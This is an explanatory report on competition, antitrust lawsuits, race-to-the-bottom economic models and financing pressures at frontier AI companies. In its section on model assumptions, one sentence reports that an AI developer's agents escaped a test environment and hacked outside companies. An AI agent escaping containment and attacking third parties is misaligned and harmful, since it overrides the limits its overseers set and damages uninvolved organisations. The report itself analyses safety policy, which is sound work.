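# Profit, competition and safety at the large AI companies, and the case for breaking them up or stopping them

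## The companies, their market and the law of competition

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few large companies, mostly American, build most of these models. They compete for customers, investors and computing power, while several of their chief executives warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Critics want courts or governments to act against the companies for different reasons. Some think the companies are too powerful, others object to what they do with personal data, and a growing number think the technology is too dangerous to develop in a commercial race.

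In the autumn of 2026, these critics sued the large AI companies for opposite reasons. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued the same companies and Meta for refusing to stop development. They want a San Francisco judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

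Both groups of plaintiffs could in principle win, because a court order to stop is different from a private agreement to slow down. But they want opposite things from the companies and are suing under different bodies of law.

### Who the companies are and what each sells

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were giants before the current AI boom. They own data centers and consumer products with very many users. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are younger and are best known for their models. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models, Claude is Anthropic's and Grok is SpaceXAI's. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk folded into his rocket company SpaceX. In October 2026, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The nonprofits' suit uses the newer name. Nvidia sells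 most of the specialized chips that everyone else depends on.

The industry has four layers, and few of these companies keep to one.

| Company | Chips | Cloud and data centers | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPUs) | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, YouTube |
| Microsoft | Designs some, buys most | Azure | Its own, and OpenAI's | Office, Windows, Copilot |
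| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium) | Amazon Web Services | Nova, and other companies' | Online store, Alexa |
| Meta | Designs some, buys most | Data centers for its own services | Its own | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| OpenAI | Buys or rents | Mostly rents | GPT series | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Buys or rents | Mostly rents | Claude | Claude Code, Cowork |
| SpaceXAI | Buys | Owns, and rents some out | Grok | Grok, the social network X |
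| Nvidia | Sells to nearly all the others | Small | Some open models | Few |

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips running together for weeks or months. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Google's TPU, or tensor processing unit, which Google long kept for its own use and its cloud customers. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. If OpenAI goes ahead, Google would be selling essential equipment to the company whose chatbot most directly threatens its search engine.

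Cloud companies put the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. They also sell AI models, so a business that already buys its computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. These cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A lab that rents its computing from a cloud company may therefore also need that company to reach its customers.

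In the model layer, the labs train and run their AI systems. Applications are the products people use, from chatbots to coding tools, and many come from smaller companies that pay a lab for access to its model. The labs build applications too, so those smaller companies often compete with their own supplier. Demand for applications also increases demand in the layers below. When Anthropic's coding and office tools sold faster than it expected, the company scrambled to sign computing deals with SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

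### Supplier, investor and rival at once

Google rents chips to Anthropic, resells Claude to its cloud customers and sells Gemini, which competes with Claude, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Amazon also supplies Anthropic, resells its models and competes with it. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing, in shares that generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

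This arrangement gives Google mixed motives. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude and a dollar of profit moves from Google to Anthropic, Google's stake is worth roughly 14 cents of that dollar. Google therefore loses less than a rival without a stake would, and has slightly less reason to fight for the customer. As a supplier, Google could also hurt Anthropic by raising prices or by serving Gemini first when chips are scarce. But the arrangement may also have helped competition, because without money and chips from Google and Amazon, Anthropic might never have grown into a serious competitor to either of them.

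Any leverage Google has over Anthropic comes mainly from its contracts, and it does not control the company through votes. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

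Other companies have similar ties. Nvidia and Microsoft were among a group of chip and cloud suppliers that agreed to buy non-voting Anthropic stock alongside the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). SpaceXAI, whose Grok competes with Claude, rents computing power on Nvidia chips to Anthropic under agreements that run to 2029. After an initial period, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, as reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), so a direct competitor can withdraw part of the computing power Anthropic needs to operate.

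### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the US, prohibits monopolization and agreements between rivals that restrain competition. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. The subscribers are suing under it, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it takes at least two parties to violate it. A company that decides on its own to slow its research, with no understanding with a rival, does not violate Section 1.

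Courts judge agreements between rivals in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds outright, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, and will not hear the defense that a particular deal did some good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefit. In the process the Supreme Court described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then offer a reason why the agreement helps competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, often at the first step, so the choice of rule matters a great deal.

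Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by unlawful conduct. Being large or charging high prices is not an offense. A plaintiff has to prove that the company has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and that it gained or kept that power through something other than a better product, business skill or luck.

All of this depends on how the court defines the market. Under the standard test, the court supposes that a single company controls every product in a proposed market, and considers whether that company could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5%. If so many customers would switch to other products that the increase would be unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow and should include those products. The right market definition for AI is far from obvious. Chatbots may be a market of their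 own or share one with search engines. Open models, which anyone can download and run, may or may not limit what OpenAI can charge. A company can also dominate one layer of the industry while trailing in another, so the claim that "Big Tech has a monopoly in AI" would have to specify a market before a court could test it.

Merger control applies before harm has happened. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars a company from buying another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". To measure concentration, the US agencies square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Four companies with a quarter of the market each produce a score of 2,500. If two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and takes the score above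 1,800. Section 7 also covers partial stakes, including a supplier's stake in its customer, but exempts shares held solely for investment. It can therefore apply to Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic even though Google has not bought control. Whether the stake is harmless would depend on how Google behaves as a supplier and a rival.

The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win recover three times their damages.

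A court that finds a violation can order a structural remedy, which changes who owns what, for example by making a company sell a business. Or it can order a conduct remedy, which leaves the company whole but requires or forbids certain behavior. In the case against Microsoft over its Windows monopoly, a trial judge ordered the company to split in two in 2000, an appeals court threw out the order the next year, and the government settled for conduct rules on how Microsoft dealt with computer makers and software developers.

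Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission enforces both, reviews large mergers under a separate regulation, and can require companies to change their structure as well as their conduct.

### What the law is supposed to protect

The statutes are short and leave a lot to judges, including what counts as harm. Since the late 1970s American courts have mostly used the consumer welfare standard, under which conduct is harmful if it leaves buyers with higher prices, less output, lower quality or less innovation. The legal scholar Robert Bork made the best-known case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), arguing that earlier courts had protected inefficient companies from competition at their customers' expense. The standard is attractive because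 it gives judges a single question, which economic evidence can help to answer.

The New Brandeis view is named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who saw very large corporations as a danger to self-government. Its supporters treat concentrated private power, including power over workers, suppliers and politics, as a harm in itself, even when prices are falling. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argued in a 2017 article on Amazon that a company can keep prices low for years while it gains control of infrastructure its rivals depend on. Khan was writing about retail and delivery, but her argument also applies easily to a cloud company that rents computing to competing labs.

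Critics reply that the New Brandeis view gives courts no way to make trade-offs. If breaking up a company would spread power more widely but raise prices by 10%, the theory gives a judge no basis for deciding whether to do it. The objection is serious, though the consumer welfare standard is less exact than it looks, because many AI products have a free version and nobody can measure the inventions that a missing competitor would have made.

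The subscribers' suit fits comfortably within the consumer welfare standard because they claim, as Huamani described it, that slower progress would reduce the value of what they pay for. But when their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, attacked the alleged pact, he warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements between the world's most powerful 'for profit' technology companies". His objection is to who makes the decisions, and it would apply even if every subscriber were better off.

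Neither view accounts well for the harm that most worries the nonprofits. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be customers of the company that built it, so a test of what buyers get for their money would not count the harm to them. Focusing on concentrated power doesn't help much either, because dividing the market among twelve companies instead of four would not make people safer if all twelve had the same dangerous model.

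### Grounds and actions

The main reasons for acting against the companies are market power, privacy and physical safety. Which action to take is a separate question. A government or court could break the companies up, restrict what they do, or stop them from developing more capable models.

The same concern can lead to different actions, though people often pair monopoly with break-ups, privacy with restrictions and catastrophe with a ban. Someone who objects to Google's market power might want it to sell its stake in Anthropic, or might accept a rule requiring it to supply rival labs on equal terms. Privacy law can stop a product, at least for a time. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Many people who fear a catastrophe would accept compulsory testing, or pacing,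 which means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping development.

Even when a complaint about the companies is fair, the proposed action may not fix the problem. Suppose a court made Google sell its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic would depend on Google a little less, which would help if the worry is market power. But both companies would go on training the same models, and they might have more reason to race each other. Someone who backs the sale on safety grounds has to explain why it would improve safety.

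Antitrust law also limits how far a competition case can address safety, because a court has to fit its remedy to the violation. A judge who found that Google had unlawfully kept a monopoly could order it to sell a business, but could not also halt work on Gemini because the model might be dangerous. Plaintiffs who want a halt on safety grounds need a different law. The nonprofits chose California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Despite its name, that statute covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in general, so the nonprofits do not have to show that anyone has a monopoly.

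## Why competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety

The nonprofits want a court to stop the companies because they do not expect the companies to hold back voluntarily. Economic theory gives this view some support. A company may take more risk than the public would accept because other people would suffer most of the harm, and it may take even more if a rival is close behind. The first problem would exist even without rivals, so it helps to start with a company that has none.

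### A company without rivals

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a new model for a few months of extra testing would cost a company $50 billion and make an accident that does $10 trillion of harm one percentage point less likely. The delay is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 billion of harm on average, twice its cost. An accident would bankrupt the company, but it can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, however much a court orders it to pay. To the company, the delay is therefore worth only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That is less than the $50 billion cost, so the company releases the model without the extra testing.

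This cost is an externality because it falls on people outside the company that makes the decision. No competitor appears in the calculation, so a monopolist worth $1 trillion would also release the model. If four such companies merged, the new company would have $4 trillion to lose, and the delay would be worth $40 billion to it, which is still too little. Tougher liability law wouldn't change the answer either, because the company would need $5 trillion of its own at stake before the delay paid for itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that the harm might be too large for an insurer to cover, and that future generations cannot sue or take their business elsewhere.

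The example leaves out customers, who also lose when a useful product arrives late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a monopolist's choice of release date matches society's when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of the benefit its customers keep to its profit. In the example, outsiders bear $9 trillion of the harm and the company bears $1 trillion, so the first ratio is nine to one. If the delay also cost customers $450 billion in lost benefits, the second ratio would be nine to one too, and releasing the model at once would be right for society as a whole. If customers stood to lose far more than that, a company could be too cautious. The externality argument is therefore strongest for models whose possible harm is enormous compared with the value of getting access a few months earlier.

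### A model of the race

Competition makes the same delay more expensive and less useful. Some customers switch to a rival while the company is testing, so the delay costs more than $50 billion. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the chance of an accident falls by less than one percentage point.

Much of the later theory starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

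A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, s. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases lowering s adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en).

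The other cases depend on what the teams know. Here x is a team's own capability, k is en − e + 1, and Δ is the leader's capability minus the runner-up's.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en), up to 1 | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | x/k, up to 1 | 1 − nμ/((n+1)k), or kⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ k |
| Everyone's capability | Leader chooses Δ/e, up to 1 | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)), plus (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e |

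With two teams, μ = 1, full enmity and no information, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would prefer complete safety (s = 1), since each would then win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But if one team dropped to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1, it would win 59.5% of the time and expect 0.54. The other team has the same incentive. The cutting stops at 0.5, because a team that cut further to 0.4 would expect slightly less. Each team then expects 0.25, half of what it would expect with complete safety. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety because each fears losing to one that cuts more.

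With μ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, when the importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety here, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

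The effect of information is the most surprising result and the least secure. In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.7. If the runner-up's is 0.1, the leader can keep safety at 0.6, but if the runner-up's is 0.5, the leader lowers it to 0.2. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds the same two effects among states racing for a military technology. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. In that paper's model, public information is less risky overall than private information, but in the table this is true only when enmity is low.

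In these models, a team that is hopelessly behind has little reason to take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state cuts corners only if it is fairly capable and its rivalry with the leader is intense. People may be less calculating than the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in a short game are a poor guide to how a board of directors would behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that companies that fall behind will avoid risks.

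### More companies in the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, the industry moves resources from safety to speed as the number of companies grows. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect building the technology to leave them worse off, because staying out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that another company causes. As Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". When there are few companies, giving each one more computing power can make the race safer because they can put more into both speed and safety.

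Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons labs hurry, using a model where each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab will accept a month's delay only if it removes enough accumulated danger. That threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. If a common rule delayed every lab, the threshold would be 0.25%, because no lab would gain on the others.

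| Labs and rules | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, but it also depends on the table's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same for any number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

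### When rivals can hold back

Drug companies also race each other, but safety in their industry has not generally collapsed. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. All three pressures are weaker for AI companies, partly because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is.

Askell and colleagues also set out when a company would be careful without being forced. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Being careful is worth a if the rival is careful too and b if the rival cuts corners. Cutting corners is worth c against a careful rival and d against a careless one. The company should be careful if

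p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful (a), 2 if it alone is careful (b), 12 if it alone cuts corners (c) and 5 if both cut corners (d). Cutting corners gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so even complete trust in the rival gives the company no reason to be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose customers leave a company that they see taking less care than its rival, so that c falls to 8. Being careful becomes the better choice whenever the company thinks the chance that its rival will be careful (p) is above 60%. Cooperation gets easier with more trust (a higher p), a bigger reward for shared restraint (a higher a), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from cutting corners alone (a lower c), or a worse outcome when both cut corners (a lower d).

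*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed outside audits and precise measurement of computing power, partly so that a developer could check that its competitors were not cutting corners on safety.

Companies also compete repeatedly, so they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Once the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, which means keeping capability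 from getting ahead of safety. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what the rival does is not. Between these thresholds, both are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Between the thresholds, both companies would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race as well. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can develop a model internally for months before anyone else notices can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing that a rival is close can make a team reckless, but teams in that model choose only once and have no chance to respond. When companies can respond to each other, being able to see that a rival has kept its word can make them more patient.

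Choi and colleagues show that risk can also slow two companies down when they use similar technology, because each may wait for the other to release first and find out whether it is safe. Competition can then lead to too few early releases rather than too many.

It is less clear whether one company can start a slowdown alone. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda told the University of Chicago that if one company convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main case, the other two labs don't respond when one lab slows down a little, and they slow down only part of the way when it slows down a lot.

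### Safer technology and bigger risks

Better safety research doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because companies can use a safety improvement to go faster at the same level of risk, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The exception is an industry whose companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. They can't go any faster, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. A small breakthrough may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones.

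Faster racing seems more likely to cancel part of the benefit of more productive safety research than to raise total risk above its original level, which happens only under restrictive assumptions. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed, but they race harder, so it falls only to 66%.

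### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but argues that a careful company can push the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a race to the top. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

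Armstrong and colleagues' model can account for the recruits and customers that a careful team attracts with one change to its formula. If they give the team back half the speed it loses through precautions, its score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with full enmity that know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 33%. If the recruits and customers gave back more speed than precautions took away, precautions would help a team win, and every team would choose complete safety.

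A company's safety practice will push rivals to copy it only if recruits and customers can see the practice and enough of them care about it. Adopting the practice must also hurt a rival less than losing those people would. Publishing a safety policy meets these conditions fairly easily. Delaying a major model for six months probably doesn't, because the delay costs a huge amount and outsiders may never learn that the company could have released the model sooner.

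Safety also depends on the companies that are slowest to copy safer practices. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the adoption problem, because pressure to be safer does not ensure that every company acts safely. For example, Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Companies can also influence each other to be less safe. Some have policies that let them judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once, or that standards could slip in steps too small for anyone to notice.

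Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A lab that leads in order to spread good practice also makes its rivals faster and closer competitors, which is what makes the race dangerous in the race models. It is also not enough for the leader to be slightly more careful than the rest. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) modelled how subsidies affect such races and found that helping the more safety-conscious developer did not reliably improve safety unless it differed a lot from its rivals. Amodei believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he runs the company that profits from it, and his main evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He now also wants legislation to limit the pace, so he evidently does not expect the race to the top to be enough.

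### How well the assumptions fit

The results depend heavily on how much a company gains by being first. When Gan halves the effect of a head start, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Business customers can also buy several labs' models from the same cloud company, which makes switching easier. But Choi and colleagues note that a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones sooner. That advantage was mostly hypothetical in 2019. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It now seems more realistic to assume that a lead is valuable, though it still falls far short of giving a company the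 whole market.

Another assumption in the models is that safety work slows a company down. This is plainly true of long tests before release, and of safety research that uses chips a lab could use to improve capability. It is less true of work that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably, because customers will pay for that.

The labs release new models repeatedly, and any lab's model can cause harm before one lab has won, so a single race with one winner is a poor description of the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Axios reported. Repeated releases give companies more chances to build trust and punish cheating, but they also make safety depend on the most careless lab as well as the leader.

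Enmity varies from one pair of rivals to another. Google would share in Anthropic's success through its stake, so its enmity towards Anthropic should be a little below 1. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first implies much higher enmity towards Chinese labs. Many people inside the American companies see themselves as trapped. More than 1,200 employees signed a petition which, Axios reported, says that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". That is good evidence that they expect their rivals not to slow down, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model such expectations are enough to keep a race going.

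The race models are too optimistic in assuming that a disaster would ruin the companies, which gives every company a strong reason to avoid one. A lab would have much less reason to avoid an accident that cost the public hundreds of billions of dollars but left the lab in business. Even Gan's common rule is best only for the labs, because it leaves out everyone else's losses. Four $1 trillion companies that trusted each other completely would still refuse the $50 billion delay.

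## How investors and spending commitments shape what AI companies do

A company that delays a model loses sales and may still have to pay for chips and data centers it ordered years earlier, before it knew how safe the model would be. Investors and suppliers put up much of the money for those orders, and they expect fast growth in return.

### What the companies spend, earn and owe

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet put about $410 billion into capital spending in 2025, much of it for data centers and chips. At the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, and they have since raised that figure. Their older businesses pay for most of this. Alphabet alone made a profit of about $130 billion in 2025. But the companies borrow more than they used to. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and set up a joint venture with the investment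 firm Blue Owl to build a $27 billion data center in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the site. This arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). But its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

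Most of the loss that makes Anthropic's accounts look worse than OpenAI's at first glance came from an accounting rule rather than spending. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and as the shares rose in value, it had to record the increase as a loss. Its cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

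| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.8 billion |
| Spending ahead | About $600 billion by 2030 (a target from February 2026) | About $900 billion (contracts) |
| Stock listing | Planned for 2027 | November 2026 |

The two figures for future spending are not quite comparable, because a company can revise a target but needs the other side's agreement to get out of a contract. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and three months later the company gave investors the much lower target in the table. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $900 billion is contractual and that nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control,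 Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing also disclosed $417 billion of future leases.

Separate companies do some of the borrowing behind these contracts. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for such companies to borrow money, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Forkast puts this debt at $71 billion. For about $30 billion of it, the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' future value, so the lenders are relying more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's.

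### The cost of an idle data center

Suppose a lab signs a five-year lease on a data center for $1 billion a month (the figures here are invented). It expects customers of a new model to use all of the data center's capacity and pay $1.5 billion a month. Shortly before the model's release, the safety team asks for six more months of testing.

If the lab could rent computing power by the month, it would start renting later, and a six-month delay for testing would cost it $0.5 billion of profit a month, or $3 billion. With the lease already signed, the lab loses $1.5 billion of sales each month and saves nothing on rent, so the same delay costs $9 billion. The lease triples the cost of testing without changing how dangerous the model is.

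In practice, the lab could use the chips to serve an older model or rent them to someone else, as SpaceXAI does with Anthropic. If those uses were worth $0.6 billion a month, the delay would cost $5.4 billion. The lab could also use the spare chips to train its next model, but then a delay meant to improve safety would speed up work on capability. If every lab paused at once, none would lose customers to a rival, but far fewer companies would want to rent the spare chips.

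Anthropic's real contracts are large enough for this to matter. Zinner says $70.7 billion falls due in the year from September 30, 2026, which is $5.9 billion a month, while third-quarter revenue was $5.6 billion a month. Still, a delay would not bankrupt the company. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that the listing added about $117 billion. The total would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over.

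The commitments for later years are harder to meet. At the third-quarter rate, $900 billion is more than 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet its commitments comfortably only if it keeps growing fast. It could hold back one model for six months and still meet them, but probably not if it stopped improving its models for several years. OpenAI has less room to delay because it depends on investors to cover its losses. If a delay made them doubt its growth, OpenAI could lose its next round of funding as well as sales from the delayed model.

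### Suppliers who invest in their customers

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If both invest the full amount, their money will cover half of what Anthropic has to pay Microsoft. Anthropic gets money and reserved access to chips. Microsoft gets a large customer, Nvidia sells more chips to Microsoft, and both gain if Anthropic's shares rise. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

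Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. That isn't a problem if the lab's own customers eventually pay enough to cover its computing costs. If they don't, the supplier loses both a customer and an investment, so it has two reasons to want the lab to grow.

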